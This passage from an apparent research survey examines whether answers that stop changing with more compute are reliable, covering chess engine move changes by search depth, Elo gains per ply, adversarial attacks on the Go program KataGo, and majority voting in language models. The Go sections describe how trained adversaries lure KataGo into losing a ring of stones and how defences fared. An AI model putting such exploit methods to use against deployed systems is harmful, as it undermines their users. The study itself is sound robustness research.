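The curve also differs between programs and between sets of positions. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline depended on the position's value (how far ahead the program judged one side to be) and on how good the program's evaluation function was. The phase of the game and the amount of material on the board also had some effect.

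Change rates are difficult to compare between programs because they depend on the evaluation function. A rate may be low because a very good evaluation function found the right move early, or because a crude one that only counts material gives many quiet moves the same score, so the program keeps whichever it considered first. Change rates also depend on the position's value, which makes it difficult to compare one program's results on two sets of positions, since one set may contain more lopsided games.

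### Searches that stop at different depths

In July 2002, Ed Schröder, the author of the chess program Rebel, posted a much larger set of counts to the Computer Chess Club message board. They covered 113,768 searches from games that Rebel had played against itself at various time limits. For each depth, Rebel recorded how many searches reached it and how many of them found a new best move there. The share that found a new best move fell from 38.9% at depth 2 to 2.9% at depth 16, and to zero from depth 29 onwards. Schröder thought the figures seemed to imply sharply diminishing returns at greater depths, and contrasted them with the common belief that doubling a computer's speed adds 30 to 70 rating points.

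However, only 2,471 of the 113,768 searches reached depth 16, and only 269 reached depth 29. In *The law of diminishing returns*, Dados (2002) replied to Schröder with the objection described earlier, that a program searches forced moves and other easy positions more deeply. He added that it searches complicated positions, which are the interesting ones, less deeply because they have more possible moves to examine. The searches that reached depth 16 were therefore not a random sample of those that began.

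A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each extra ply changes the best move 30% of the time in 500 hard positions and 2% of the time in 500 easy ones, for an overall change rate of 16%. If time runs out on 480 of the hard positions and 20 of the easy ones, the rate among the remaining 500 is 3.1%. It has fallen by about four-fifths, although deeper search is as likely as before to change the move in each kind of position.

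In the experiments with DarkThought and Crafty, every position reached the same final depth, so none dropped out. Comparing their change rates with Rebel's gives a rough idea of how much selection matters:

| Depth | Share of Rebel's searches that got this far | Rebel | DarkThought | Crafty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 38.9% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| 6 | 95.5% | 26.2% | 24.5% | 27.4% |
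| 8 | 90.3% | 21.8% | 25.1% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 15.5% | 24.2% | 17.2% |
| 12 | 20.7% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 16.9% |
| 14 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 15.5% |

Up to depth 8, while at least 90% of its searches were still running, Rebel's rates were close to those of the other two programs. A gap opened as searches dropped out, and by depth 14 Rebel's rate was less than half that of either other program. We would expect this pattern if selection caused much of Rebel's steep decline, but it doesn't prove this because the programs and positions also differed.

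Rebel's counts don't show how often the best move would have changed if every search had continued. At depth 12, 2,350 of the 23,496 searches still running found a new best move, and another 90,272 had already stopped. The rate for the full set would have been 2% if none of the stopped searches had changed at that depth, and 81% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the counts alone don't narrow the range.

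Schröder also counted how often Rebel's score moved by at least half a pawn. These large changes fell from 22.3% of searches at depth 2 to 3.1% at depth 9, then rose to 5.3% at depth 14. At depth 16, there were 127 large score changes but only 72 new best moves, so the scores of some positions were still changing substantially while the chosen move stayed the same. Schröder warned that the score count was unreliable because it included positions in which one side was already a rook or queen ahead, where scores tend to fluctuate. In such a position, or one with a single sensible move, an unchanged best move is weak evidence that deeper search would reveal little more.

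Averaging over all the moves in a game can also hide the ones that matter most. Dados believed that most moves in a chess game are easy and that two or three hard ones decide the result. If so, a program could have a low overall change rate and still gain a lot from searching deeper on those few moves.

Searching every position to the same depth keeps positions from dropping out, but it doesn't give each position the same amount of compute. A complicated position takes much longer to search to 14 plies than an endgame with few pieces. Two programs at "depth 14" may also have looked at very different sets of continuations. Heinz points out that in a true fixed-depth search, every line has the same length. In practice, "fixed depth" usually means that the program stops after a set number of rounds of iterative deepening, and within each round it still cuts some lines short and extends others.

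### Stockfish on 960 starting positions

All of these move counts come from programs of the 1980s to the 2000s. A more recent experiment, reported in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025), recorded changes in Stockfish's scores instead of its moves. Stockfish 17.1 evaluated all 960 starting positions of Chess960, a chess variant in which the arrangement of the back-row pieces varies. At depth 30, Stockfish gave White an average advantage of 0.33 pawns and scored all but one position in White's favour.

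Barthelemy then examined which arrangements had the highest and lowest scores at different depths. At depth 10, number 702 scored highest, with an advantage for White of 5.89 pawns. By depth 15, the highest score was only about 1.16. At depth 30, number 333 came first with 0.81. At depth 40, the highest scores were about 0.79, and number 333 had dropped to roughly 0.5. The arrangement that Stockfish scored as most favourable to White was therefore different at depths 10, 30 and 40. None of the top three at depth 10 was in the top three at depth 20 or beyond.

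The overall distribution of scores was much more stable than this ranking. This is probably partly because the highest of 960 scores is likely to be an overestimate. An arrangement can come first because it is very good for White or because the search has missed one of Black's defences, and a deeper search will tend to lower the score in the second case. Number 333 came first at depth 30, so some fall by depth 40 is unsurprising. Barthelemy recommends that anyone who names the most favourable arrangement also check how stable the result is across depths.

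The changes in ranking also differ greatly in importance. Between depths 10 and 15, the highest score fell by almost five pawns, about the value of a rook. At depth 40, the leading arrangements had nearly equal scores, so a further change of leader might barely affect White's prospects. The arrangements with the lowest scores changed repeatedly, but the lowest score was −0.21 at depth 10 and −0.18 at depth 30.

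## Whether fewer changes mean stronger play

Matches between a program and a copy that searches one ply deeper can test Newborn's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the deeper copy's lead should shrink as the best move changes less often.

*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) describes a puzzle in the results of matches between two copies of a program, one searching deeper than the other. In chess, the deeper copy scored roughly 80% of the possible points, equivalent to a lead of about 240 Elo points, and this advantage seemed constant as both copies searched deeper. In Othello and checkers, however, each extra ply brought a smaller benefit than the one before.

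"Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess" argues that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs make so many errors at depths up to 9 plies that match results don't show them. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose two copies of a program play each other, with one searching a ply deeper. Both make serious errors at random, the one with fewer errors wins, and equal numbers give a draw. If the shallower copy averages 20 errors per game and the deeper one 17, the deeper copy scores 69%. If they average 10 and 8, the extra ply removes two errors instead of three, but the deeper copy still scores 68%.

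When errors become rare, the model gives a different pattern. In each row below, the extra ply removes a fifth of the errors.

| Errors per game, shallower copy | Errors per game, deeper copy | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 64% | 8% | 28% | about 130 |
| 5 | 4 | 56% | 13% | 31% | about 90 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 50% | 19% | 31% | about 60 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 39% | 33% | 28% | about 40 |

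Heinz found much the same pattern in real games. He played seven matches between copies of Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs in 2000, set to search to neighbouring depths from 5 to 12 plies. Together with a calibration match, these came to 17,150 games. As the depth increased, the deeper copy won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. This shows that steady losses are compatible with a shrinking advantage, though it doesn't prove that Fritz's errors behaved as they do in the model.

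Heinz needed this many games because the differences between neighbouring matches are small. A score from 3,000 games has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, compared with about 8 for 100 games. He established diminishing returns at the 95% confidence level. A later note, *Self-play*, recalculated his figures and found the evidence somewhat stronger than he had thought.

Over roughly the same depths, the change rates of DarkThought and Crafty fell from about 26% at ply 6 to 16% at ply 12. Changes and rating gains therefore declined together, as Newborn's hypothesis predicts. This is weak support, because almost any two quantities that fall with depth will be correlated, and the change counts and match results come from different programs.

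Elo gain per ply also differs from Elo gain per doubling of compute, because searching one ply deeper usually takes more than twice as much compute. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains that programs save time with alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. Even when this works very well, each ply takes about six times as much compute as the one before, or 2.6 doublings. A gain of 240 points per ply would then be about 93 points per doubling. Newer programs skip many more moves, so each extra ply takes less compute. A modern program could therefore gain fewer points per ply than an old one but just as many per doubling.

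Hex, a board game without draws, gives a cleaner measurement. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), AlphaZero agents learned Hex by playing against themselves, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, a lead of about 120 Elo points per doubling. Performance rose smoothly with compute, and extra compute at test time could substitute for extra training. The paper cautions that this smoothness may be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

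### What a rare change is worth

Schröder suggested that Rebel's low change rates at great depth implied sharply diminishing returns. Young (2002), in *Re: The law of diminishing returns*, replied that changing even 2% of moves could add a lot to a program's rating, a point much like Dados's.

Young's argument depends on how much each change is worth. As a rough approximation,

gain in score per game ≈ moves per game × change rate × average gain per change

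In a game of 50 moves by each side, a 2% change rate gives an average of one changed move. If that change adds 0.05 points to the expected score, the deeper copy scores 55% against the shallower one and leads by 35 Elo points. If it adds 0.005 points, the lead is only about 3 Elo points. The change rate is 2% in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to determine which lead is correct.

Each change can be worth less at shallow depths because changes are common. A 30% change rate would alter 15 moves in the same game, so an average gain of 0.02 points per change would produce the 80% score that Junghanns and colleagues describe. At greater depths, rating gains will fall more slowly than the change rate if the remaining changes mostly correct subtle but decisive mistakes, and faster if they mostly switch between equally good moves.

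Young also expected the returns from extra depth to diminish faster in games between players rated 2200 than in games between players rated 2500, because stronger players set deeper tactical problems. He thought Rebel's self-play games probably contained many open positions, in which programs find the best move quickly, and that extra depth should keep helping for longer in closed positions.

Because of draws, a small Elo lead doesn't necessarily mean that deeper search rarely finds better moves. Regan reports a near-universal belief that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, even a perfect player can win only when its opponent makes a mistake that loses the game. Suppose a program never loses to a copy of itself that searches less deeply, but draws 90% of their games. It scores 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points. If the draws rise to 98%, the lead falls to 7 points. The deeper copy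 might still find many better moves, but the shallower one plays well enough to draw anyway.

Elo ratings get compressed near perfect play. In 2015, when the best engines were rated above 3200, *Depth of Satisficing* suggested, based on its model, a rating ceiling below 3500. A small rating gain near such a ceiling is weak evidence of how many moves changed, or of how large the improvements would be against an opponent who made more mistakes.

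### Answers that change late in the search

Changes of answer are more informative about individual positions. Regan's colleague Tamal Biswas studied "swing", which is how much a move's score rises or falls as an engine searches deeper. A sound sacrifice tends to swing up, because it looks bad until the search reaches the reward, while a move that falls into a trap swings down. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that players rated around 2700 found the best move 70% of the time when its upward swing was small and 30% when it was large.

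Regan and Biswas also looked at positions in which people had chosen an inferior move. At each search depth, they compared the engine's average score for the moves played with its average score for the best moves. The moves played often scored higher at shallow depths, but the best moves overtook them at some greater depth. That crossover depth rose steadily with the players' ratings, from near zero for novices to just over 10 for the strongest. The pattern held with both Stockfish 6 and Komodo 9 on over a million moves from tournament games.

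Better players thus made mistakes that took a deeper search to expose. Their mistakes also took a deeper search to expose when they had plenty of time than when they were short of it. The depth at which an engine changes its preferred move can therefore be evidence of how difficult a position is and how skilled the person playing it is, but it is weaker evidence of the engine's own skill. Regan and Biswas could interpret the crossover because they had a record of human choices and an engine much stronger than the people who made them.

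A position with a settled, equal engine score may still be easier for people to play from one side. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, selected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored as almost exactly equal at depth 28, and whose scores at depths 20, 25 and 28 agreed within half a pawn. Park then compared White's results in online games that passed through these positions, 16.1 million occurrences, with what the players' ratings predicted.

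White typically scored about two percentage points more or less than expected, depending on the position. The differences were small, but positions that favoured one side in one group of accounts tended to favour the same side in a separate group and in games played eight months later. In 71 positions, the difference was at least five points in the same direction in both groups.

Park tested three measures of how settled the search was: the standard deviation of the score across depths, its range, and its change over the last step. The first two were modestly higher in the 71 positions with skewed results than in the rest. In a random pair with one position from each set, the position with skewed results would have the less settled score about 62% of the time. The change over the last step did not separate the two sets, and none of the three measures predicted how large the skew would be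 in ordinary positions.

These skews don't show that Stockfish was wrong. A position can be equal with perfect play but harder for one side to handle, and players also choose openings they have prepared. Leela Chess Zero, an engine of a different type, also evaluated 1,660 of the 1,661 positions as nearly equal. But the stability check didn't guarantee that Stockfish's evaluations would stay nearly equal in deeper searches. When Park extended the searches to depth 36, the evaluations of 267 positions (16%) moved outside the range that had counted as equal.

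### Deeper search as an answer key

Researchers often have no better reference than a strong engine. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) graded human moves with the program Rybka 3 at a depth of 13 plies, because they considered it far enough ahead of people to be "relatively omniscient". Stronger players chose the engine's preferred move more often, and lost less when they chose a different one. The figures below are for games from 2006 to 2009.

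| Players' Elo rating | Agreement with Rybka's first choice | Average loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |

The agreement rate rises by only 13 points from club players to the world's elite. Many positions have an obvious move that nearly everyone finds, and others have several moves of almost equal value. The average loss distinguishes the players more clearly because it measures how much value each disagreement lost. But in many events, the same players lost 60% to 70% more per move when they were half a pawn ahead than when the position was level, so Regan and Haworth rescaled the losses and left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

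The reference in this method can be imperfect, but it must be much better than the players. If a player were stronger than Rybka at 13 plies, the method would count some of that player's best moves as mistakes. An evaluator who studies the strongest available system has no stronger system to use as a reference, and the obvious candidate is the same system with more compute.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in Go, where players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. They mainly studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a simulation or visit.

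Since there was "no ground truth in Go", Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 simulations as an examiner. They took positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and added one or two stones that should have made no difference to the result. They then looked for altered positions in which KataGo, with fewer simulations, made a bad move. A move counted as bad if, by the examiner's estimate, it cut the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Choosing a different move from the examiner's wasn't enough, because a Go position can have several good moves.

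The attack found such a mistake in every game with 1 to 25 simulations and in 68% of games with 50, so more search removed some of the mistakes. The attack needed only one success per game and had on average about 600,000 altered positions to choose from, so these figures are not error rates for normal play.

The examiner used the same kind of network as the program it was checking, so the added stones could mislead it too. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues gave it a hint, which was the best move it had found before the stones were added. Suppose the examiner first puts the player's chance of winning the altered position at 40% because it has overlooked a good move. It then tries the hinted move and puts the opponent's chance at 5%, which leaves the player with 95%. The examiner keeps the higher figure.

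Three amateur players also checked a random sample of the results. They could confirm every mistake KataGo's network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search. The other 30% were too subtle for them, so the deeper search was the only evidence that those moves were wrong.

This approach can reveal errors that disappear with more compute or a good hint, but not errors that both versions make.

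### Errors that survive more search

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an error of this kind. They trained an adversary, an opponent that played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

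| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it would have needed over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The extra search helped. With only 50 games, though, the last two win rates each have a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance.

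For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. An evaluator who used this estimate to measure reliability would have been badly misled.

The way KataGo searches helps explain why more compute didn't solve the problem. Lan and colleagues point out that when the network gives the right move a very low initial probability, the search may take a long time to consider it. The network also evaluates the positions that the search reaches, so if it misclassifies a doomed ring as safe, it can repeat that mistake throughout the search. With unlimited simulations, the program would eventually examine every possible outcome and find the best move, but ten million visits per move were far too few to guarantee this.

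These results show that KataGo's weakness persisted with more search, but not that it kept choosing the same wrong move. It may well have chosen different moves at 4,096 and 10 million visits and still lost, so a count of changed moves could have been high even though most of the games ended in defeat. In some games, its estimated chance of winning also swung wildly before settling on a loss, so the error wasn't always stable from one move to the next.

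KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

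| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks involved capturing a ring, but more search affected them very differently. The attack that had won 81% of games won almost none when the program used eight times as many visits. Another attack on the same program still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Someone who had tested only the first attack might have concluded that more compute would fix the weakness.

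Ordinary games would probably not have revealed the weakness either. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited KataGo, though many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019. KataGo can play excellently in normal positions and still fail in these unusual ones, which rarely arise unless an opponent aims for them. A change rate measured on a random sample of game positions would miss the failure for the same reason.

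Chess programs have similar weaknesses. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) mentions collections of peculiar chess problems that people can solve by reasoning but that are difficult for superhuman programs. In these cases, a person who understands the position is a better reference than a deeper search by the same program.

A proof is an even better way to check whether an engine's later answers improve on its earlier ones. The 140-terabyte Lomonosov tables, which Regan describes, give perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. In Go, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyzes 83 problems about whether a group of stones can survive, for which solvers found complete proofs. But these methods cover only small endgames and local fights. Positions with most of the pieces still on the board are far too complex to solve, so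 a deeper search remains the usual reference for them.

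## Repeated sampling and majority votes in language models

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples a language model several times and returns the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang et al. (2023) had models reason step by step in each sample. The reasoning could differ between samples because only the final answers counted as votes. Researchers often call this majority voting, although the winning answer may get less than half the votes.

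Voting raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one line of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40. In the 2022 preprint, Wang et al. described the method as "entirely unsupervised" because it needs no labels or extra training, though they did need labels to measure the improvement in accuracy.

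*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, though only slowly after about 40. That can be true of a benchmark average, but not of any question on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

Suppose a model's samples are independent and each possible answer has a fixed probability. Let p₁ be the probability of the most probable answer and p₂ that of the second most probable, with p₁ larger than p₂.

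1. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. This is the law of large numbers.
2. Once every share is less than (p₁ − p₂)/2 away from its probability, the modal answer's share is above (p₁ + p₂)/2 and every other share is below it. The modal answer therefore wins.
3. The chance that all the shares are this close approaches 100%, so the vote converges on the modal answer.

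The proof does not depend on which answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, as a result, the vote's accuracy on a single question approaches 100% with more samples if the modal answer is right, but falls to zero if it is wrong, even though the right answer will almost certainly appear among the samples.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45. The remaining 0.25 is scattered over so many other wrong answers that no two samples share one. If ties are broken at random, the vote behaves as follows:

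| Samples | Vote is right | Vote returns the common wrong answer | Right answer appears at least once | Two independent votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 30% | 71% |
| 3 | 30% | 52% | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | 30% | 70% | 96% | 42% |
| 25 | 19% | 81% | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 100 | 4% | 96% | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 400 | 0.02% | 99.98% | over 99.9% | 0.05% |

At first, voting mostly eliminates the scattered answers, so accuracy stays near 30%. After that, the common wrong answer wins more often, and accuracy on the question falls to almost zero. Over the full range of budgets, the change rate falls from 71% to almost zero, which an evaluator who reran the vote at each budget might take as a sign of growing reliability.

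Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that this fall is exponential. If the modal answer is wrong and has probability v, and the right answer has probability r, the chance that the right answer wins a vote over b samples is at most

(1 − (√v − √r)²)ᵇ

In the example, the expression in brackets is about 0.985. At 100 samples the limit is 22%, well above the actual 4%, but by 1,000 samples it is below one in a million.

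The vote can also converge on a right answer with a probability of 0.30. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over ten alternatives, for example, each would have a probability of 0.07. The right answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong answer, but an evaluator without labels doesn't know which answer is right.

### Where extra votes stop helping

Over a whole benchmark, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. They measured it using samples that other researchers had released from three Llama models, which Meta published in 2024. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

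| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | Single sample right | Vote right | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and changed little afterwards. The voted answers had settled, but more than half were wrong. For many of those problems, the right answer appeared in at least one sample but lost the vote. Voting was still much more accurate than taking a single sample. Only 20% of the problems had the right answer in more than half of the samples, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

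Accuracy can also rise and then fall as votes are added. In a hypothetical benchmark, half of the questions behave like the example above, and the other half are easy ones that the model gets right in 90% of samples, always making the same mistake in the rest. The average accuracy is 60% with one sample, 65% with nine, 60% with 25 and 52% with 100. With more votes, it approaches 50%, below where it started, although each additional vote makes the results more stable.

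In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted how many questions voting harms in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A majority vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis using 47 of the questions and registered it before analyzing the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

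Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy on most questions while raising the average, because the gains can be larger than the losses. If the most common answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most common one with a probability just above 25%, voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Llama's results are less informative because its single answers were barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

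### Agreement as a signal of correctness

An evaluator might hope to avoid these losses by trusting only votes in which most samples agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The students took 50 samples per question, and Ding defined agreement as the share of those 50 that gave the most common answer.

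In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise together. The full-sized GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation on GPQA. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

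The students didn't record which version of each model they used, and some may have shared code. Ding therefore reran part of the test with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), but both models were right on 48% of questions. Some of the answers marked wrong may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

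Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Repeating the question with the options in a fixed order would not have revealed this, because the same bias toward certain positions would affect every sample.

Bahuguna's two models also show how little high agreement can mean on hard questions:

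| Samples agreeing with the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B, answer right | Llama 3 8B, answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

The groups contain only 35 to 84 questions, so the small differences between them could be due to chance. Still, nearly half of Qwen's high-agreement answers and most of Llama's were wrong.

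Agreement is more informative on some other benchmarks. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that agreement tracked accuracy well on competition mathematics and trivia questions. That fits the earlier finding that many base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. But even highly accurate models can be wrong when most of their answers agree. Bahuguna describes a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, and the models answered about nine in ten correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions, 60% of the errors were on questions where at least 80% of the answers still agreed.

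Agreement is a better guide to when to stop sampling. Bahuguna tried a rule that took eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise used a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64, but it needed about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Early agreement predicts the result of a larger vote, so these rules save compute whether the answer is right or wrong.

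A settled vote therefore identifies the model's most common answer to a question, but agreement alone doesn't show how likely that answer is to be right, which also depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of question. Among GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement, GPT-4.1 was right on 52%, while GPT-4.1 mini, when prompted to reason step by step, was right on 72%.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

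Voting works best when a model's errors are scattered across different wrong answers, so it matters whether this is true of modern reasoning models. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* using Qwen3, which can answer with its reasoning mode on or off without any change to its weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary model wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in size and training as well.

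The study took eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Six other sets of results for comparison, some from the other models and some from the same weights in the other mode, brought the total to 74,944 samples. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two "15", then 4 of the 10 possible pairs match, and the chance is 40%.

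| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME | 14.1% | 26.3% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| AMC | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

Wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all ten were in the same direction. A simple preference for certain option positions can't be the cause, because the weights were fixed and the model would have had the same preference in both modes.

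Models also solve many problems with reasoning on, and the problems they still miss might be ones that tend to produce the same wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems on which both modes had produced at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems. In the other nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on, by a median of 12.4 percentage points.

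More concentrated errors should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, however, going from one sample to a vote over eight closed about a quarter of the gap between starting accuracy and 100%, both for models that reasoned and for those that did not. The reasoning models gained 1.1 points and the others 3.5, but the reasoning models started at around 95% and had less room to improve.

Reasoning had two effects that roughly cancelled out. It concentrated the errors, but it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Voting corrects little on the other problems, because the right answer is already the most common one.

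With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's remaining errors were slightly harder to detect without labels. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.918 instead of 0.952 on MATH-500, and 0.805 instead of 0.869 on the other benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that looked more confident, using eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly improved on a plain vote.

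### Guarantees from labelled answers

Sampling alone cannot guarantee accuracy, however many samples are taken. Suppose a model answers A in 90% of its samples and B in the rest. The samples would be the same whether the correct answer was A or B, but the majority vote would be right only if it was A. A formula that used only the samples would have to give the same accuracy in both cases.

*CITE* (2026) certifies, without labels, that a vote over 64 to 1,024 samples has found the modal answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives another such rule, which needs at least 53 samples for 95% confidence, even if they all agree. These certificates guarantee only that more sampling would be unlikely to change the result, which may still be wrong. Li and Long found that, with nine samples per problem on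 MATH-500, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one 28.4% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Mouzouni's paper, first posted in February 2026 and revised in November, shows how labelled questions make a guarantee possible. The method is called conformal calibration:

1. Collect n questions with known acceptable answers, sample the model ten times on each, and rank its distinct answers from most to least common.
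2. For each question, record the rank of the first acceptable answer. The rank is 1 if the vote was right.
3. To allow a 10% failure rate, sort these ranks from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it M.
4. For each new question, return the model's M most common answers.

If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its rank is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 positions, so it exceeds M at most 10% of the time. With 99 labelled questions, M is the 90th smallest rank. If the vote was right on at least 90 of them, M is 1 and the evaluator needs to return only the vote's answer. If it was right on only 80, the evaluator must return at least two answers to each new question.

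When none of the ten samples is acceptable, Mouzouni places the missing acceptable answer one rank below the last sampled one, and the method returns a warning whenever M reaches that rank. The method guarantees that, at least 90% of the time, the returned answers include an acceptable one or the warning correctly indicates that none was sampled. If M is 2, every question with a unanimous answer gets the warning, even when the model got it right. For GPT-4.1, M was 2 on three of the five benchmarks, and 72% to 90% of the test questions got a warning. The guarantee therefore holds on average over many questions but gives little information about a particular unanimous answer.

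Mouzouni also reports how often the most common answer was acceptable on the labelled questions, with a small correction. This "reliability level" ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1 nano on a test of academic knowledge to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. Some caution is needed with the second figure because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers.

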